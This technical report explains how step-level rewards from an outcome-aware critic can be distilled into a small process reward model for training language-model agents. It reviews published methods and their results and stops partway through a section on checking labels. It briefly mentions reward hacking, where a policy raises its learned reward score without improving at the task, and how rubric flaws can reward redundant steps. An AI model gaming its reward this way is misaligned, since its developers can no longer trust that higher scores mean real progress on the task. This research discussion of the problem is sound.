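# Distilling step-level rewards from an outcome-aware critic into a small process reward model for language-model agents

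## The problem: one reward for many steps, and a critic too expensive to keep calling

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over many turns. At each turn, it writes an action, such as a search query, a click or a line of code, and then reads the observation that comes back. Each turn is called a step, and the full record of one attempt, from the instruction to the last observation, is called a trajectory.

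Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the weights of the model being trained, called the policy, to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The checker usually returns a single number at the end of each attempt, called the outcome reward, which is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it did not.

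An outcome reward is cheap and, where a program can verify the answer, fairly reliable, but it contains no information about individual steps. A strong language model can supply some of that information by reading the finished trajectory and its outcome, then labeling the steps that helped. Calling a strong model on every trajectory can be expensive, so a developer may call it on only some of them and use the labels to train a much smaller model that scores steps on its own.

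### What one reward hides

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, give the example of an agent that must find the founding year of the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor. Suppose the agent may search four times and goes about it like this:

1. It searches for "Sergei Tokarev" and gets short entries on several people, one of them an ethnographer.
2. It searches for "Sergei Tokarev ethnographer" and gets a page that names Moscow State University.
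3. It searches for "Tokarev ethnographer university career" and gets the same page again.
4. It searches for "Moscow State University founding" and gets the year 1755.

The agent answers 1755 and earns a reward of 1. The third search added nothing, but it receives the same reward as the second. As Tian and colleagues point out, an agent that guessed 1755 would also earn 1. If the agent had misread the last page and answered 1775, its useful searches would have earned 0. This example is invented, but *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows a real case in which a search agent makes redundant searches and still reaches the correct answer.

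Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to an outcome. The problem is much older than language models. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) opens with Marvin Minsky's question from 1961: "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" An answer would be a number for each step. For example, in one search episode from *TRACE* (2026), the step that opened a match report naming the right venue has a credit of +5.86, and the next step, a text search that found the same fact again, has 0.00.

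### One advantage for every step

A common way to turn outcome rewards into weight updates is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. The policy attempts the same task $G$ times. If attempt $i$ earns the outcome reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

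The advantage $A_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the reward for attempt $i$ is above or below its group's mean. The optimiser makes the tokens that the policy wrote in attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose that two of eight attempts at the Tokarev question succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. All four searches in the episode above, including the useless one, receive +1.73.

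GRPO can still teach a policy to drop useless searches, but only by comparing many attempts. If repeated searches appear as often in failures as in successes, the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel. If they waste the search budget and so appear more often in failures, they slowly become rarer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, judges that the shared advantage works reasonably well when the model writes a single reasoned answer. Agent trajectories, however, run from ten to more than a hundred turns, and in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In a failed trajectory, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. Zhang does not claim a general law relating length to noise, since the noise also depends on the baseline and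 on which trajectories the policy produces.

The problem is worse when every attempt in a group fails. Every $R_i$ is then 0 and equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing about the task from the group. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations commonly add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) This happens often at the start of training. Fan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with eight attempts per task on two standard tests for agents. In the first iteration, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The untrained model solved 7.6% of the ALFWorld evaluation tasks, and at that rate eight independent attempts would all fail 53% of the time, which is close to the observed 9 of 16. Their training code also subtracts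 a small penalty for malformed actions, so the policy can still learn about format from these groups.

Groups in which every attempt succeeds have the same defect. *DAPO* (2025) deals with both by discarding such groups and sampling more until the batch is full. The price depends on the task. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of attempts before a group contains both a success and a failure is, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025),

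$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

This comes to 3 attempts at a success rate of 50%, about 20 at 5% and about 100 at 1%. The extra attempts only restore the signal between trajectories, and every step within a trajectory still receives the same number.

### Process rewards, and a critic that sees the ending

An outcome reward model is a trained model that scores the whole trajectory in place of a checker. A process reward model (PRM) scores the individual steps. The usual reason for wanting a PRM, given in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), is that a trajectory with errors or spurious steps can earn full reward if its answer happens to be right. Step scores are equally valuable when a trajectory fails, because some of its steps may still have been useful. In one group of eight ALFWorld attempts reported by Fan and colleagues, every attempt failed, but step scores still separated the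 actions that reached and opened the fridge and picked up the potato from the actions that did nothing.

The score of a step has different meanings in different papers. In mathematics, it usually indicates whether the step is correct. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) defines it as the reward the agent can expect if it takes this action and then continues as usual. This report focuses on a third meaning, the step's contribution to the outcome that actually occurred. An outcome-aware critic ("the critic") is a strong model that judges this contribution after the episode, given the whole trajectory and its outcome or the reference answer. The score it assigns is called the attributed step reward.

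CriticSearch, for example, gives a language model with frozen weights the question, the full trajectory and the correct answer. The model labels each search Good or Bad, and these labels become rewards of 1 and 0. For the Tokarev episode, the labels would probably be Good, Good, Bad, Good. Hindsight (later steps, the outcome and the reference answer) makes the judgement easier, because the critic can check whether the agent ever used what a search returned. But it can also mislead the critic, since an action that looks bad afterwards may have been the best one available given what the agent knew at the time. Zhang observes that most current methods do not separate a poor decision from missing information. Knowing the outcome is also not enough to tell whether a step contributed to success or the agent was lucky.

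The other difficulty is the cost of running the critic. Fan and colleagues trained for 150 iterations of 16 tasks with 8 attempts each, or 19,200 trajectories per run. If each were as long as the software-engineering trajectories in Zhang's survey, a critic would have to read about 2.5 billion tokens, and as many again for a second run. The cost varies, though. Zhang and colleagues used critics of only 3 and 7 billion parameters, the same size as the policies they trained, and Fan and colleagues paid less than $20 per ALFWorld run for step scores from a ready-made model. The case for a cheaper substitute is strongest when trajectories are long, there are many runs, and only a large model judges well.

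The standard way to make such a substitute is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model, the student, to reproduce a large model's outputs. Outside work on agents, for example, *Codifying the Judge* (2026) reports training a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 20,000 pairs of answers labelled by automatic judges. In this report, the student is a small PRM trained to reproduce the critic's step labels.

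### The pipeline

The whole procedure has seven stages.

1. Collect trajectories, failures included. Tian and colleagues deliberately generated theirs with a weaker model, because a near-perfect agent leaves almost no bad steps to learn from.
2. Label the steps with the critic, which sees each trajectory to its end.
3. Check a sample of the labels, for instance against human judgement.
4. Train the student on the labels. Its input is often only the prefix: everything up to and including the step in question, and nothing after it.
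5. Test the student on trajectories it has not seen, to find out how much of the critic's judgement it has kept.
6. Use the student's scores.
7. Audit. Send a random sample of new trajectories to the critic, and some of them to people, and compare their labels with the student's scores.

The last stage is needed because the policy changes as it trains. The student soon has to score behaviour that was not in its training data, and its scores may drift from the labels the critic would give. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) therefore depicts the process as a loop in which a better policy produces new data for the next reward model.

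The student has two uses at stage 6. During training, it can score finished trajectories, so that the useless third search no longer earns as much as the second. It can also guide a running agent. Choudhury's agent proposes 16 candidate actions at each turn and takes the one that a PRM scores highest. On ALFWorld, this raised success from 73.9% to 84.3% for an early version of the agent, and from 88.1% to 91.0% for the final one. That PRM learned from repeated attempts, without a critic. A student that guides a running agent must work from the prefix alone, whereas one that scores finished trajectories could also read the later steps.

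### Where process reward models came from

Early work on process reward models for language models focused on mathematics. The best-known early data set, PRM800K (2023), consists of solutions in which people marked each step. Such labels are accurate but slow to produce, so researchers soon looked for automatic ones. Math-Shepherd, as Zhang describes it, samples several continuations from each step of a solution and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. OmegaPRM uses divide and conquer to find the first error more efficiently.

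Choudhury applied the idea to agents in early 2025. In each round of training, his method runs the agent 10,000 times, repeating the same tasks, and averages the final rewards of all attempts that took the same action in the same situation. This is easy in a text game. In other environments, a developer who wants to replay step 12 has to restore the earlier state, which is hard when web pages change and calls to outside services fail or cost money. Labels written by a language model require no replay, and they became a serious alternative from late 2025, with CriticSearch and its successors. People have also labelled agents' steps, in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents.

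DeepSeek's developers tried process reward models early in their work on the reasoning model R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the documented reasons: a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning, an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a learned process reward encourages reward hacking (the policy raises its score without getting better at the task) and needs retraining. The first objection is much weaker for agents, because each action and its observation form a natural step, but the others apply fully.

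### Other routes to step credit, and how much evidence is direct

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 and sorts methods by how they compute credit. Monte Carlo methods restart the agent from an intermediate point and measure how often it succeeds. Temporal-difference methods train a model to predict the final reward and credit a step by how the prediction changes. Some methods use the Shapley value, a game-theory measure that averages a step's marginal contribution over all possible orderings, and others measure how much information a step adds. The remaining family uses a language model as the critic. Distillation from an outcome-aware critic belongs to this last family but adds a second model. *From Search to Decision* (2026), a review of search agents, places CriticSearch among the retrospective methods, which work from completed trajectories or known answers.

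Zhang warns that scores from critics, judges and PRMs are proxies for a step's causal effect until someone compares them with a suitable test, such as returning the agent to the same state, having it act differently and seeing whether the outcome changes. Even a student that copies its critic perfectly has the same limitation.

Very few studies directly test the full procedure, in which a critic that knows the outcome labels an agent's steps, a smaller model learns from the labels, and the smaller model then trains or guides an agent. ARCO comes closest. A strong model, gpt-5.4, scored the steps, and the researchers adjusted the scores to sum to each trajectory's final reward. Models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then learned to predict the adjusted scores from the prefix. Agents trained with these models beat every baseline on exact-match accuracy in all six combinations of data set and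 policy. The margins over the best baseline were 0.8 to 2.8 points on 500 questions, where a single score has a standard error of about two points, so the consistency is more persuasive than any one result. The small model also kept learning during the agent's training, so the gains cannot all be attributed to distillation.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang et al., 2026) distilled a 9-billion-parameter judge from larger models and used it to train agents that operate a computer. These agents solved 3.3 percentage points more test tasks than agents trained with the usual rule-based checker. But the judge itself determines whether the agent succeeded, and in the main experiments its step scores entered the reward only as an average over the trajectory, so the result is stronger evidence for distilled judges than for step-level credit.

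In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried distilling step judgements from a 32-billion-parameter model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one, and the result was a clear failure. The student improved during distillation, but its rewards made the agent's training unstable, and using it to guide the running agent brought no lasting gain. The researchers blame the fixed training data, which no longer matched the agent's behaviour as its policy changed. The step judgements were based on the trajectory so far, without its outcome, so the experiment is evidence about distillation but not about hindsight.

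Much of the remaining evidence comes from mathematics, recommendation, images and robot video, and it applies unevenly to agents. A reader can often check a line of algebra immediately, whereas the value of a search query depends on what the search engine returns and what the agent does with the results.

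## Getting step labels from a critic that knows the outcome

Zhang observes that using a language model as a critic has no direct counterpart in classical reinforcement learning, which assigned credit using rewards and value estimates. Published methods differ in what outcome information they give the critic and what rules they require it to apply, and the critic's labels depend heavily on both choices.

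### One call for the whole trajectory

Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentEvolver*, describe a simple arrangement. Their system trains tool-using agents on tasks that it generates itself, and step labels are one of its components. The labelling works like this:

1. Software formats the finished trajectory as one prompt. It contains the task, every numbered step with its action and observation, and an overall performance score.
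2. A strong model, Qwen-Max, writes a short analysis of each step and then judges it GOOD or BAD. It covers all the steps in one response, so it can consider how one step depends on another.
3. The software converts GOOD to +1 and BAD to −1.
4. It standardises these numbers within the group of attempts at the same task and adds them, with a small weight, to the outcome reward.

The exact numbers in the third step matter little, because after standardising, any two values give practically the same result, provided that GOOD gets the larger one. Another passage of *AgentEvolver* gives BAD as either 0 or −1, and ModelScope's documentation for the code suggests +0.2 and −0.2.

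The critic's rules for labeling a step GOOD or BAD depend on the outcome. If the overall score is positive, a step is GOOD if it contributed to the solution and BAD if it was irrelevant, neutral or detrimental. If the score is zero or negative, a step is GOOD only if it actively corrected or mitigated an error, and BAD if it introduced an error, propagated one or failed to fix one.

In the successful Tokarev episode, the agent's first search is GOOD because it turned up an ethnographer of that name and led to the right university. If the agent made the same four searches but misread the last page and answered 1775, the first search could not be GOOD, because there was no error for it to correct. Strictly, it would not be BAD either, but the critic has to choose, and the "only if" wording favors BAD. The same search, with the same results, would then get a different label because of a mistake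 three steps later.

The label therefore partly reflects the outcome, however good the critic is. This is a particular problem for distillation. Suppose half of the trajectories succeed, and the critic labels 80% of steps GOOD in successes and 20% in failures. A student that only guessed whether a trajectory would succeed, and gave every step in it the same label, could agree with the critic on 80% of steps without knowing which ones helped. A developer can look for this effect by comparing the share of GOOD labels on similar early steps in successes and failures.

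According to ModelScope, the labelling function in the code takes its overall score by default from a source named "advantages". If these are group-relative advantages, a positive score means that the attempt beat its group's average, not that it succeeded. Zhai and colleagues used graded rewards that also reflected efficiency, so a correct but slow attempt could fall below the average and be labelled by the rules for failures.

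### How much the labels added

To find out whether the step labels helped, Zhai and colleagues trained agents with the outcome reward alone, with the step labels alone, and with both. They tested the agents on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of calling software functions. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

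| Policy | Training signal | AppWorld | BFCL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Both | 38.4 | 56.8 | 47.6 |
| 7B | Outcome only | 33.6 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| 7B | Step labels only | 20.2 | 51.3 | 35.7 |
| 14B | Both | 59.2 | 64.9 | 62.0 |
| 14B | Outcome only | 54.6 | 60.3 | 57.4 |
| 14B | Step labels only | 42.5 | 63.4 | 53.0 |

Using both signals gave the best results in every case and made training faster. On AppWorld, the 14B policy trained with both signals reached 90% of the outcome-only policy's best result in 40 training steps, while the outcome-only policy took 90. On BFCL, they took 20 and 60 steps. The step labels had a weight of only 0.1 in these runs. A much larger weight sped up early learning but worsened the final result.

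Zhai and colleagues write that step labels alone "consistently" did worse than the outcome alone. That is true of the averages and of AppWorld, but on BFCL step labels alone did better at both sizes, by 2.3 and 3.1 points. One possible reason is that the outcome reward was imperfect. The training tasks were synthetic, so another language model had to score each attempt against a reference solution. The step labels also contained outcome information, because the critic had read the score before writing them. The experiment is good evidence that step labels add something to an outcome reward, but much weaker evidence about what they could do without one.

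### A critic with the correct answer

CriticSearch gives the critic simpler rules and more information, including the correct ("gold") answer. Zhang and colleagues' prompt applies the same rules to successes and failures. A search is good if it contributes to the final answer or provides partially useful information. It is bad if it repeats an earlier search, goes in the wrong direction or returns incorrect information because the agent phrased the query unclearly. Under these rules, the four Tokarev searches should be labeled Good, Good, Bad and Good even if the agent answers 1775.

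The labels enter training through a weighted sum. If $r_t$ is 1 for a good search and 0 for a bad one, and $A$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the attempt, then step $t$ gets

$$\tilde A_t = \alpha\,\frac{r_t}{\sum_u r_u + \varepsilon} + (1-\alpha)\,A$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.25. In the earlier example, where two of eight attempts succeeded, a successful attempt had an advantage of +1.73. With three good searches, each good search would now get about +1.38 and the redundant one +1.30. In a failed attempt, the good searches would get −0.35 and the redundant one −0.43. So training still encourages the redundant search in the success and discourages the useful ones in the failure, only a little less than before.

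Even so, the labels improved the agents. The policies trained on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts, with at most four searches per question. The table shows exact-match accuracy for the 7B policy on HotpotQA and three other question sets.

| Critic | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 40.0 | 18.7 | 40.8 | 35.3 |
| 7B, without gold answer | 44.9 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.6 | 36.6 |
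| 7B, with gold answer | 44.2 | 42.8 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 38.4 |
| 30B, with gold answer | 46.1 | 43.2 | 20.5 | 40.8 | 37.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger critic trains a better policy on average. Their results for the 3B policy support this, as the average rose from 34.3 with a 3B critic to 36.5 with the 30B one. For the 7B policy, the larger critic gave a lower average, although it did better on three of the four question sets. The lower average comes entirely from Bamboogle, where the difference was eight questions out of only 125.

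The apparent value of the gold answer depends on the same small set, Bamboogle. Giving the critic the answer raised the average by 1.8 points, but 1.4 of those points came from seven Bamboogle questions, and on HotpotQA the critic did slightly better without the answer. Excluding Bamboogle, the average is 33.5 with no critic, 34.9 with a critic that lacks the answer, 35.5 with one that has it, and 36.6 with the 30B critic. A critic without the answer also keeps most of its hindsight, because it still reads the later steps. The safest conclusion is that having a critic helps. Part of the benefit is stability, since training on the outcome alone collapsed after about 400 steps. Results for collapsed runs come from the last checkpoint before the collapse.

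Zhang and colleagues also recruited 12 people to rate each action in 20 trajectories, then measured how closely several automatic labelling methods matched the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with about 80% agreement. Giving every step the outcome of its trajectory did worst. If the usual limit of four searches per trajectory applied, the sample contains at most 80 searches, and 80% agreement has a margin of error of about nine points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the best method from the worst, but not to rank methods with similar scores. High agreement also would not rule out the errors that language-model judges tend to make, which the next section covers.

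An outside test gave mixed results. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) reran CriticSearch on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions, using newer policies and gpt-5.4-mini as the critic. With a 4B policy, it beat GRPO on all three and raised the average from 60.1 to 62.3. With a 2B policy, the average hardly moved, from 54.1 to 54.3, because CriticSearch gained about three points on search questions but lost about three on WebShop. The method's rules concern searches, so it is not surprising that search was the task where it worked at both sizes.

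The critic was also cheap in these experiments. With the 4B policy, Jung and colleagues paid between 7 and 17 cents per training step for it, or roughly $7 to $17 per 100 steps. In the original experiments, a training step took 111 seconds with the 7B critic, compared with 115 for a comparable method without a critic. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of added time to the agent making fewer redundant searches.

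### Working backwards from the answer

A critic given only the gold answer still lacks the intermediate facts that lead to it. *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye et al., 2026) recovers those facts first, by giving a language model the question and the verified answer and having it search the live web for the facts that connect them. For a training question whose answer is the skincare brand CeraVe, the model recovered six clues, including the ingredient ceramides; L'Oréal, which bought the brand; and L'Oréal's founder Eugène Schueller, who graduated in 1904.

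A second prompt then scores each step of a trajectory separately against these clues. Every step starts at 1.0, and the score changes as follows:

- plus 0.8 for discovering or verifying a correct clue;
- plus 0.4 for ruling out a wrong candidate;
- minus 0.8 for dismissing a correct clue;
- plus 1.0 for submitting the right answer, or minus 1.0 for submitting a wrong one.

The changes add up, and the total cannot go below 0 or above 2. In one failed attempt at the CeraVe question, the agent found the link between ceramides and the brand at step 22 and earned 1.8. At step 35 it verified two clues, which raised the total to 2.6, capped at 2.0. At step 56 it abandoned the evidence for CeraVe and returned to a wrong candidate, which left it with 0.2. It submitted a wrong answer at step 64 and got 0.

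This method separates the label from the outcome better than AgentEvolver's. The outcome affects only the label of the step that submits the answer, and steps 22 and 35 keep their credit even though the attempt failed. Across 8,500 trajectories, nearly 10% of the steps in failed trajectories scored above 1.0, and about 4% of the steps in successful ones scored below 1.0.

The rubric doesn't penalise repetition, and verifying a clue earns as much as discovering it, although Lu and colleagues say that their method suppresses redundant actions. The third Tokarev search found Moscow State University for the second time, so it could earn 1.8, like the search before it. The 4% figure therefore probably understates the number of wasted steps. The agents trained on these scores also produced longer trajectories than agents trained with ordinary GRPO. Lu and colleagues see this as better exploration,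 but rewarding agents for confirming the same fact again would also lengthen trajectories.

The training results are still good. A 4B agent trained by reinforcement learning on the step scores solved 37.3% of BrowseComp, a set of very hard search questions, compared with 33.5% when trained on trajectory-level rewards. It also scored 2 to 5 points higher on the other four benchmarks. The method suits questions with one verifiable answer and an identifiable chain of evidence. A step on a different but equally valid route would earn only the neutral score. It is less clear what the clues would be for a task such as fixing a bug, where many solutions may be acceptable.

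### Labels from repeated attempts

Monte Carlo methods label a step without a critic by sampling $K$ continuations from it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual ways of turning these continuations into a label. The soft label is the fraction that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Choudhury pools complete attempts instead of restarting the agent midway. If $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of attempts that took action $a$ after the history $s$, the label is

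$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}(s,a)}\;\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ of attempt $\tau$, $t$ is the step at which the attempt took the action, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With a single reward at the end and no discount, $\hat Q$ is the success rate of the attempts in the set. If only one attempt reached that point, the label is that attempt's outcome, so the method adds no information beyond the outcome reward.

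These labels have the advantage of resting on observed results rather than a model's judgment. Unlike a critic's labels, though, $\hat Q$ measures the chance of success after an action, not what the action contributed. Suppose the agent answers the Tokarev question correctly 90% of the time once it has found the university. If the redundant third search leaves that chance unchanged, the search gets a soft label of 0.9 even though it contributed nothing. An action's contribution is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it.

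The label also depends on the model that continues the attempt, as *SCAN* (2025) points out. If a weak model succeeds from a sound step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations will fail in 66% of cases, and the hard label will be 0. If a strong model can recover from a mistake 30% of the time, at least one of eight continuations will succeed in 94% of cases, and the mistake will be labeled 1. Training also changes the policy, so labels from an early version gradually go out of date.

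In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of label, along with human labels. They trained process reward models on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels, on the same solutions labelled by a 72B language model, and on 264,000 solutions labelled by people. When the models had to find the first error in a solution, their average F1 scores, which combine accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, were 40.1, 46.5 and 56.5 respectively. The order reversed when they had to choose the best of eight solutions, though the differences were small. Models trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 65.9%, compared with 65.3% for the language model's labels and 64.9% for people's.

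Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain the first result by arguing that Monte Carlo labels estimate future success, while a process reward model for mathematics should judge whether the present step is correct. This objection is weaker for agents, because a search query is rarely correct or incorrect in itself, and its effect on the chance of success is close to what a developer wants to know. The stronger objections for agents are practical, since Monte Carlo labelling requires many extra runs and a way to restore the environment.

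Some methods use a critic to reduce that number. Jung and colleagues give a language model a successful attempt and the failed attempts at the same task, and it proposes a segment of one to four steps that may explain the different outcomes. They restore the environment just before and just after the segment, run the policy eight times from each point, and take the difference in success rates as the segment's contribution. The segment gets extra credit only if the difference is positive.

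This beat CriticSearch by an average of 5.2 points with the 2B policy and 2.1 with the 4B one, with both methods using the same language model. On search questions, 62.5% of the model's proposals led to a positive difference, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen segments. Using the larger gpt-5.4 instead of gpt-5.4-mini produced slightly worse policies on all three tasks.

Eight runs from each point still give a noisy estimate. If a segment had no effect and the policy succeeded half the time from both points, the measured difference would still be positive about 40% of the time. For training a student model, the larger drawback is how few labels the method produces. It checks at most one segment per group, so a run of 100 training steps with 16 groups each yields no more than 1,600 labelled segments, all from successful attempts. These may be more useful for checking a critic's labels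 than for training the student.

### Binary, three-way or graded labels

AgentEvolver and CriticSearch both use two labels and put useless and harmful steps in the same category. A repeated search wastes a turn, while a search that sends the agent after the wrong Tokarev may ruin the attempt, yet both are labeled BAD. A third label for neutral steps would separate them. Collecting it takes almost no extra work, and a developer who later needs only two labels can merge them. Adding the third label later would require calling the critic again.

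Graded scores contain more information than two labels if the grades are meaningful. Zhai and colleagues chose two labels partly because scores on a continuous scale need careful calibration across tasks. ABSeeker's rubric offers a way around this by having the critic identify specific events, each with a fixed value. The values are still arbitrary (nothing shows that finding a clue is worth exactly twice as much as ruling out a candidate), but they are the same for every trajectory.

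Evidence from mathematics also favours simple labels, but only on filtered data. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found little difference between hard and soft Monte Carlo labels on 3 million unfiltered examples. After they removed the examples where a language model and the Monte Carlo labels located the error differently, hard labels did substantially better. Their soft labels were success rates over eight continuations, though, so the result may not carry over to a critic's grades.

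The label needs a precise definition, whatever its format. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the question of how necessary each action was, given that the attempt succeeded. This is a stricter test than whether the action helped. The first Tokarev search helped, but an agent that already knew he was an ethnographer could have succeeded without it.

### One pass or several

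Labelling a whole trajectory in one call takes little compute and lets the critic notice repetition. But the published evidence for it comes from short episodes, with up to 30 steps in AgentEvolver and four searches in CriticSearch. The CriticSearch prompt contains the instruction that the number of scores must match the number of searches twice, which suggests critics sometimes miscount even at that length.

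The alternative is to call the critic once per step. If every call includes the full trajectory, a software-engineering trajectory of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens would require the critic to read about 8.4 million tokens instead of 131,000, although reusing processed text between calls can reduce the cost. ABSeeker keeps its calls short by giving the critic the clues instead of the rest of the trajectory, which may be why it cannot penalise repetition. For long trajectories, a reasonable compromise is to label overlapping blocks of steps and include a summary of the rest, though none of these studies tests this.

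A developer can also label the same step several times. *DC-W2S* (2026), which concerns biological reasoning, collects binary labels from several automatic labellers and gives each step a reliability score of one minus the variance of its labels. With five labellers, the score is 1 if they all agree and 0.76 if they split three to two, close to the formula's minimum of 0.75. The developer can then treat the less reliable labels differently in training. The same score can be computed from repeated calls to a single critic, but it then measures only that critic's consistency, and a critic can be consistently wrong.

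Having the critic label the steps a second time with the outcome hidden would be more informative for distillation. If it labels many early steps differently, the original labels for those steps reflect how the episode ended more than the steps themselves.

### What to store

The labels will outlast the conditions that produced them. Months later, someone may want to know whether the student has drifted from the critic, and will need to recreate the critic exactly. That requires at least the following for each trajectory:

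- the full prompt as the critic received it, not only the template;
- the exact version of the critic model and its sampling settings;
- the outcome information it saw, and where that came from;
- its complete response, including the reasoning before the labels;
- the version of the policy that produced the trajectory.

The published methods show why a template is not enough. The prompt printed in CriticSearch has a place for the trajectory but none for the gold answer, so a reader cannot tell how the critic received it. AgentEvolver's score might be a reward or an advantage, depending on a setting. ModelScope's sample configuration identifies the critic only as "qwen-max", and a provider can change the model behind such a name. If that happens, an audit would compare the student with a different critic and could mistake the change of critic for drift in the student.

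The critic's reasoning is worth saving because it shows which rule the critic applied. Lu and colleagues require their critic to return a score, the numbers of the criteria it used and an explanation that names the relevant clues. If the developer later decides to penalise repetition, they can use the explanations to identify steps that confirmed a clue the agent had already found, and recalculate the scores without calling the critic again. The total before the upper and lower limits are applied is also worth saving, because a step that verified two clues and a step that verified three both receive a final score of 2.0.

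Finally, the archive should record which trajectories were not sent to the critic. To save money, ModelScope recommends skipping trajectories whose advantage is close to zero and labelling only during the first 20 epochs of training. Both settings make sense when the labels serve only to train the agent. But a student's training data would then lack groups in which every attempt failed equally, as well as all trajectories from later in the agent's training.

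## Checking the labels before training on them

The student learns any consistent pattern in its critic's labels, including consistent mistakes. Random labelling errors largely cancel out over thousands of examples, but if the critic labels every repeated search GOOD, the student learns to reward repeated searches, and more data of the same kind will not help. Developers therefore need to look for systematic errors before training. Such checks are not yet routine. *My FAULT* (2026), which assigns step credit using verified diagnoses of an agent's errors, observes that earlier methods analysed trajectories in words but did not check whether the errors they identified were real.

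### How well strong models label agents' steps

The most direct evidence comes from *AgentProcessBench*. Five models of varying strength attempted the same 200 tasks: multi-fact questions from HotpotQA, web research from GAIA, function calling from BFCL and simulated customer service from τ²-Bench. People then labelled all 8,509 steps in the 1,000 trajectories:

- +1 if the step was correct and clearly advanced the task;
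- 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, such as following a valid link that turned out to be dead;
- −1 if it was wrong or harmful, such as misreading a result, inventing evidence or repeating a failed action unchanged.

The annotators also followed an error-propagation rule. After an error, every later step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. If an agent picked the wrong Sergei Tokarev and then carefully read three pages about him, all three readings would get −1. The rule settles many doubtful cases, but it also spreads labelling mistakes, because an annotator who marks the first error three steps too late will mislabel three steps.

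Twenty language models then labelled the same trajectories. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which a model's label matched the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the model put the first −1 at the same step as the annotators, or matched them in marking no step −1. The table gives overall results, in percent, for some of the models.

| Labeller | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
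|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 40.7 |

These models are no longer the strongest available, and a current critic would probably do better. But their scores are less impressive than they look, because a labeller that marked every step +1 would score about 63% overall, well above Qwen3-8B, and about 77% on BFCL, where only three of the 20 models beat it. These estimates are based on the number of steps and the class shares in each part of the benchmark.

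The best proprietary model and the best open one also gave +1 too often. Both were least accurate on neutral steps, which they usually labelled +1. A student trained on such labels would be too lenient. On the longest quarter of trajectories, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22.

The benchmark's prompt shows the model the complete trajectory but tells it to avoid hindsight and judge each step on what the agent knew at the time. An outcome-aware critic judges each step's contribution to the outcome, so it could disagree with the human labels even when it assigns credit correctly. A developer therefore cannot assume that the critic's benchmark score measures how accurately it assigns credit.

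It is also unclear whether to adopt the error-propagation rule. The researchers had three models pick the best of eight attempts at GAIA questions, using step labels made with and without the rule. Dropping it lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 50.9% with one model and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% with the third. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 53 questions, so the largest difference would be seven questions. The rule also has a drawback for credit assignment, because it counts one mistake many times.

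### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose that people and a critic both label 200 steps, and the results are as follows.

| | Critic: GOOD | Critic: BAD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: GOOD | 172 | 8 | 180 |
| People: BAD | 18 | 2 | 20 |
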